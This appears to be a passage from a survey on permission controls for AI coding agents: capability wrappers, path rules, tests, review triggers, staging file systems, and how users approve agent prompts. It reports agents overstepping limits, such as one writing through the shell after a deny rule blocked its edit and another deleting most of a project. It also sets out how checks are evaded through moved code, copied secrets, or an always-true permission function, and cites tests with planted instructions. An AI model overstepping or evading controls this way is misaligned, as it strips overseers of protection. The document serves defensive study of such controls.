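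Odersky and colleagues apply this to agents by having them write short Scala programs instead of making ordinary tool calls. The programs must use a restricted version of Scala that lacks the features that would let them hide a capability from the compiler. The contents of secret files arrive in a wrapper that accepts only functions with no outside effects. For example, an agent can have a separate, trusted model summarise a secret document, but the summary stays in the wrapper and the agent never sees the text.

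In 131 trials with each of two models, no secret reached the agent's output when the wrapper was on. Without it, Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept the secrets safe in 98.5 percent of trials and MiniMax M2.5 in 91.6 percent. Writing Scala had little effect on the agents' performance. On a benchmark of real software problems, MiniMax M2.5 solved 41.7 percent with Scala and 43.3 percent with ordinary tools, and on simulated customer service tasks all three models tested did slightly better with Scala.

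The wrapper follows data much better than a path rule does, because anything the agent computes from a secret stays wrapped. But the system identifies secret files by their folder, so a password copied into an old test file outside that folder reaches the agent as ordinary text. Programs the agent starts, such as compilers and test runners, are also outside the compiler's control, so Odersky and colleagues recommend adding a sandbox where security is critical.

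*LACUNA* (2026) uses the same feature of Scala in programs that leave gaps for an agent to fill with code. The agent's code can use only the capabilities available at the gap. Moving the gap may therefore change the agent's permissions, but the compiler checks the agent's code against what is available there.

### A check that lets everyone through

Capabilities limit what code can reach, and code can do harm without reaching anything new. The invoice application's permission function doesn't open a file or use the network. Suppose an agent replaces its body with a single line:

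```python
def may_open(user, invoice):
    return True
```

Every customer can now open every invoice. The new function uses no more authority than the old one, and perhaps slightly less, since it no longer reads the invoice. A tool like Capslock would find no new abilities in it. LavaMoat and Deno would not block a similar function in JavaScript, and in Scala its type would still show no outside effects. Odersky and colleagues say their system doesn't try to ensure correctness, because an agent that performs only safe operations can still produce wrong results.

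Granting effects wouldn't help either. The application exists to show invoices to customers, so the grant has to allow that. A more precise grant could allow the application to show an invoice only to its owner, but some other code has to determine who the owner is, and a mistake there would have the same result.

Narrower references, such as the `invoices` object, reduce the amount of code that can make this mistake. But the code that creates the object needs access to all the invoices and has to compare each invoice's owner with the customer. If an agent gets that comparison wrong, the object will return other customers' invoices without exceeding the database access the team deliberately gave it.

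## How can the three kinds of rule be combined, and at what cost?

Path rules, semantic checks and capabilities tend to fail on different changes, so a team benefits from using them together. For example, a permission function that returns `True` for everyone stays within every limit on what code can reach, but a test that logs in as one customer and requests another's invoice would catch it. The drawbacks of combining them are interruptions, false alarms and the work of keeping all the rules correct.

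### One change, four layers

Suppose a user asks the agent to let customers download a year's invoices as a spreadsheet. The invoice team has set up four layers:

- **Sandbox.** The agent's commands can write only in the project and can reach only the package registry.
- **Path rules.** The agent can't read `.env` or edit the harness settings, the build script or the security tests. Changes to `auth`, `settings.toml` or the lock file need approval from the security team before merging.
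- **Semantic check.** Security tests and an import check run on every change before it merges.
- **Narrow rights.** In production, the pages run in a process without the database password. A second process checks the session and the invoice's owner before it hands anything over.

The agent installs a spreadsheet package and writes `pages/export.py`. It also moves the ownership comparison out of `auth/permissions.py` into a new `shared/ownership.py`. The export page takes the customer's number from the web address, so anyone who changes that number can request another customer's invoices.

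The sandbox has no effect on this mistake, which is entirely inside the project. It limits what the new package's installation script can do, but that would matter only if the agent had picked a bad package. The path rules don't block the export page either, but the change touches `auth` and the lock file, so a security reviewer has to look at it. The reviewer looks at the package and the moved comparison, but may not read the export page.

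The tests find the fault by logging in as one customer and requesting every page with another customer's number. They take the list of pages from `app.py`, so they include the new page automatically. Tests with a fixed list would have missed it. The import check also fails, because `auth` now imports from `shared`, so the agent has to put the helper in a protected folder.

If the fault had reached production, the second process would have blocked the request for the invoices, and the customer would have seen an error. But if the agent had broken the ownership comparison itself, that process would have returned the wrong invoices. The team depends on the tests and the reviewer to catch a fault like that.

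### A path rule as a trigger for review

In this arrangement the agent may edit `auth`, and the path rule only decides who has to read the result. The main argument for this is that it disrupts less work. In the invented example, denying the whole dependency closure would interfere with 18 of the team's 40 monthly tasks. Sending those 18 to a reviewer instead would take six hours a month, at 20 minutes each, and the agent could finish all of them. The team can therefore list many more paths than it could under a deny rule.

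Review at merge also has the advantage of coming after the agent has finished, so the agent has less reason to put the change somewhere worse. A refusal in the middle of a job leaves the agent with an unfinished task and other files to try.

Developers seem to want this kind of pause. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 people who use coding agents. Half already required extra human review for high-risk changes, and 65 percent wanted the agent to check in before it changed critical, production or security-sensitive code. About half had intervened because an agent had changed more than they asked, and fewer, about a third, because it was about to modify files it shouldn't touch.

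Like a barrier, a trigger keyed to paths misses code that has moved outside those paths. If the ownership comparison had stayed in `shared/ownership.py`, the next edit to it would not need the security team's approval. The trigger may even do some harm, because a change with no security reviewer assigned looks irrelevant to security.

The objection is right, and it suggests that a path used as a trigger should only add scrutiny. The semantic check has to run on every change, regardless of which files it touches. Auto mode does the opposite for edits inside the project, which skip the reviewing model because of their location. This keeps routine coding fast, but an edit to the permission function gets no real check until the review at merge.

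The team can also write a test that checks its review list against the code. Python records which file defines each function, so the test can find the permission function through the code that calls it and fail if the function's file isn't on the list. If a colleague moves the function to `shared/access.py`, the test fails until somebody updates the list. The test wouldn't detect a helper extracted from the function, but the import check would.

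### What people approve

How well a review works depends on how attentive the reviewer is. Anthropic reported in its account of auto mode that users accept 93 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts. This figure is widely quoted, but the account doesn't give the sample or the period. In August 2026, Anthropic put the figure at 97 percent.

A high approval rate is weak evidence of carelessness, because if one request in 100 is harmful, a perfect reviewer approves 99 percent. The study in which paid testers refused only 13.6 percent of planted dangerous commands is much better evidence. Users also reject 39 percent of the plans Claude Code presents, compared with 3 percent of permission requests. Plans may need changing more often, but people probably also read a description of a whole job more closely than a shell command that comes after dozens of others.

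According to Anthropic, 62 percent of users have either turned off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115, warns against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because they may only show fatigue. A harness that turned such approvals into a standing rule could keep allowing actions that the user had approved only out of fatigue.

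People who carefully review an agent's code don't seem to review its approval prompts with the same care. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 105 people said they carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, and 61 percent of them often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. The figure for the other respondents was 67 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Often approving just one type this way was enough to be counted, and the answers were self-reported. For individual types, the share ranged from 21 percent for reading secrets to 36 percent for using the internet or connected tools.

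People who inspected diffs, line-by-line listings of what changed, were less likely to let through four of the seven types, including access to secrets and destructive commands. This is mildly encouraging for review at merge, where reviewers see a diff. But 55 percent of respondents found large or multi-file changes hard to review, and restructuring produces many such changes.

Writing rules in advance doesn't necessarily help. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the request. People who reviewed each action individually blocked 60 percent of those seven. People who first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of action blocked 40 percent, although they faced fewer prompts (an average of 10.9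 instead of 18).

Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group, a person had approved 133 at the prompt. These were everyday errands, and participants may have welcomed some of the unrequested actions, such as a call to the airport to confirm a flight. Still, an "ask" rule only postpones the decision until the prompt appears. If the invoice team would never let an agent change how long a login lasts, `settings.toml` belongs on the deny list.

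### False alarms among 1,000 changes

Suppose the team merges 1,000 changes, 10 of them harmful. If a check catches a share t of the harmful changes and wrongly flags a share f of the harmless ones, then the share of its alarms that are real is

10t / (10t + 990f)

Anthropic has published rates for auto mode's fast first pass alone and for both passes together. Yan also tested a model that sorts tools by their consequences, such as spending or deleting, so that a rule can cover them. With a "never" rule in force, the model failed to stop 14 percent of the tools it should have stopped and stopped 4 percent of the others.

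| Check | Harmful changes caught, of 10 | Harmless changes flagged, of 990 | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode, first pass only (misses 6.6%, false alarms 8.5%) | 9.3 | 84 | 10% |
| Auto mode, both passes (misses 17%, false alarms 0.4%) | 8.3 | 4 | 68% |
| Model that sorts tools (misses 14%, false alarms 4%) | 8.6 | 40 | 18% |
| Auto mode in the earlier stress test (misses 81%, false alarms 19.8%) | 1.9 | 196 | 1% |

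Anthropic measured tool calls and Yan measured tool descriptions, so none of these rates would carry over exactly to merged changes. But they show how easily false alarms outnumber real ones when harm is rare. Nine in ten alarms from the first pass are false. The second pass removes nearly all of those but misses about one more harmful change. At 20 minutes per alarm, a person would need about 31 hours to check the first pass's alarms and four hours to check those that survive both. The time saved justifies the extra miss if people handle the alarms, but not if another program can check them with little compute. If only one change in 1,000 were harmful, fewer than one in five alarms would be real even after both passes.

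A path trigger on the whole closure does worse by this measure. If it flags 45 percent of harmless changes, as in the invented workload, the team reads about 446 harmless changes along with the 10 harmful ones. If the list is complete, reviewers see every harmful change, but they still have to recognise it as harmful.

Reviewing every change that either of two checks flags reduces misses but adds false alarms. If a short path trigger flagged half of the harmful changes and 5 percent of the harmless ones, adding it to both passes of auto mode would raise the number of harmful changes flagged from 8.3 to 9.2 out of 10, and the number of false alarms from 4 to 53.

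That calculation assumes the two checks miss different changes. In restructured code they would probably miss some of the same ones, because a renamed file can fall outside a path rule and also mislead a model that reads the code. A test that sends requests to the running application doesn't have this weakness, so it is a better check to combine with a path trigger.

### Mistakes in the rules

All this assumes that the rules do what their author meant. *Claude Code deny rules* (Bell Main, 2026) describes a training project split between two repositories, one for code and one for teaching material, each with a folder called `content`. Bell Main's team had added the rule `Edit(./content/**)` to the code repository to protect its `content` folder. Claude Code resolves a path that starts with `./` relative to the current folder. The agent's session began in the code repository and then moved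 to the other one, so the rule blocked the folder that the agent needed to edit and left the intended folder unprotected.

The agent made its edits through the shell instead, and told Bell Main. Bell Main at first thought the refusal came from a safety rule against the deliberately insecure examples in the teaching material. A rule on the code repository's `.env` had the same fault. In both cases the missing protection produced no error message. The team noticed only because the misplaced rule also interfered with work.

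The likely fix was to delete one dot, but the team put it off until it could test that Claude Code refused both edits and shell writes from the top of the project, from a subfolder and from the other repository.

Some products make such tests easier. Codex lets authors attach examples of what a command rule should and shouldn't match, and checks them when it loads the rule, according to *Harness Engineering* (2026). In the *Permission Denied* experiments, a script ran before each agent started. It attempted the forbidden operations to confirm that they failed and some permitted ones to confirm that they still worked. If a required test failed, the researchers discarded the environment and set up a new one.

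Without measurements to go on, Rashidi suspects that mistakes in writing policies cause at least as much risk as failures to enforce them.

### Rules learned from past runs

Software can also write the rules. In *AgentGuardian*, Abaev, Klimov and colleagues (2026) recorded 60 ordinary runs of an application and grouped similar tool inputs. A language model then condensed each group into a pattern, such as one for the file paths that a tool may read. The resulting system also learns the usual order of tool calls and flags runs that depart from the patterns or that order.

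On a research assistant and an IT support agent, it caught 18 of 20 violations and wrongly rejected 8 of 80 legitimate runs. It also flagged six more legitimate runs in which the agent had made a mistake on its own, such as inventing a file name. At those rates, excluding the six, it would catch nine harmful changes among the team's 1,000 and raise about 99 false alarms.

Learned rules also need careful review. One rule in Abaev and colleagues' paper matches text files in almost any folder because of the last part of its pattern, although they present it as limiting an agent to two folders. Patterns learned from only ten runs accepted practically any input. A learned path pattern also describes where files were during the recording, so after a restructuring it would block legitimate work in a new folder and allow access to a secret that someone had moved into an old one.

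### Staged changes

Approval in advance makes most sense for actions that nobody can undo. For changes to files, the system can let the agent go ahead but keep the agent's changes apart from the real files until the user decides whether to apply them. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, built YoloFS, a Linux file system that does this.

The study began with 290 public reports of agents misusing files. Weaknesses in the harness contributed to 218 of them, errors by the model to 168 and the user's approvals to 105, and many reports involved more than one of these. Where the outcome was known, 40 percent of the damage could not be fully undone. Public reports favour dramatic cases, so they are better evidence of what goes wrong than of how often. Strict rules also caused trouble. One user turned off protection against deletion so that an agent could clear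 out duplicates, and the agent later deleted 90 percent of the project.

When an agent writes to a file under YoloFS, the new content goes into a separate store, and the agent sees the project as if the change had been made. After each command, YoloFS takes a snapshot and lists the files that the command created, changed, renamed or deleted. The agent can return to an earlier snapshot, but only the user can apply the changes to the real files. If a formatter rewrote `auth/login.py`, the file would appear in the list no matter which program had opened it.

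Nobody can undo the reading of a secret, so YoloFS uses path rules to control those reads. The rules can pause a program while the user decides, but like other path rules, they don't cover copies of the secret elsewhere.

Zhong and colleagues tested Claude Code on 11 tasks in which a routine command did hidden damage, such as a formatter that deleted documentation. Without YoloFS, the agent let the damage happen in ten tasks. With YoloFS, it noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, it accepted the damage as part of the job, once after a deployment script had deleted the source folder, but the changes still needed the user's approval. On 112 routine tasks, YoloFS cut the average number of prompts from 0.9 to 0.4 without lowering the success rate. Codex, with its own sandbox, also averaged 0.4.

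The damaged projects had 10 to 41 lines of code, so an unexpected deletion was easy to spot. In the invoice application, the faulty default `NO_OWNER = "deny"` would appear as one new file and a small edit to another, both of which the user had asked for, so the team would still have to run its security tests on the staged version before accepting it. Staging also can't recall an email or reverse a change to an outside database.

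### Has anyone compared them?

Rashidi's July 2026 survey includes five works on isolation, such as sandboxes, and six on access control, including capabilities. None of them compared an isolation system with an access control system on the same benchmark, so they don't show which type stops more harm or how much a team gains by using both.

Singh and Srinivasa (2026), in *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, have since run a small comparison of this sort. In 300 runs, an agent did short tasks, some of them containing planted instructions, under five arrangements:

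| Controls | Runs with harm, of 36 | Ordinary tasks completed, of 24 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 24 |
| Check on tool calls | 6 | 24 |
| Sandbox | 0 | 12 |
| Both, with approved messages sent from outside the sandbox | 4 | 24 |
| The same, plus a check on what each message contains | 2 | 24 |

The sandbox arrangement prevented all the harm by cutting off the network and blocking changes to protected files, but without the network, every ordinary task that had to upload something failed. Sending approved messages from outside the sandbox let those tasks succeed but also allowed some of the harm, because the check approved messages by destination, regardless of content. A path rule that approves edits by location has much the same weakness. A content check, which looked for lines copied from sensitive files, removed half of the remaining harm. Singh and Srinivasa used one model and ran each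 task only twice per arrangement, so the differences between the smaller numbers mean little.

Other comparisons measure coverage instead of harm. Toyoda and colleagues worked out which actions pass through a control, but not whether the control would make the right decision about them. *The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not* (2026) compares permission rules with a container, a sandbox and a written instruction in a table that its author filled in by judgement. None of these comparisons includes a semantic check on code changes or restructures the code after the rules are written.
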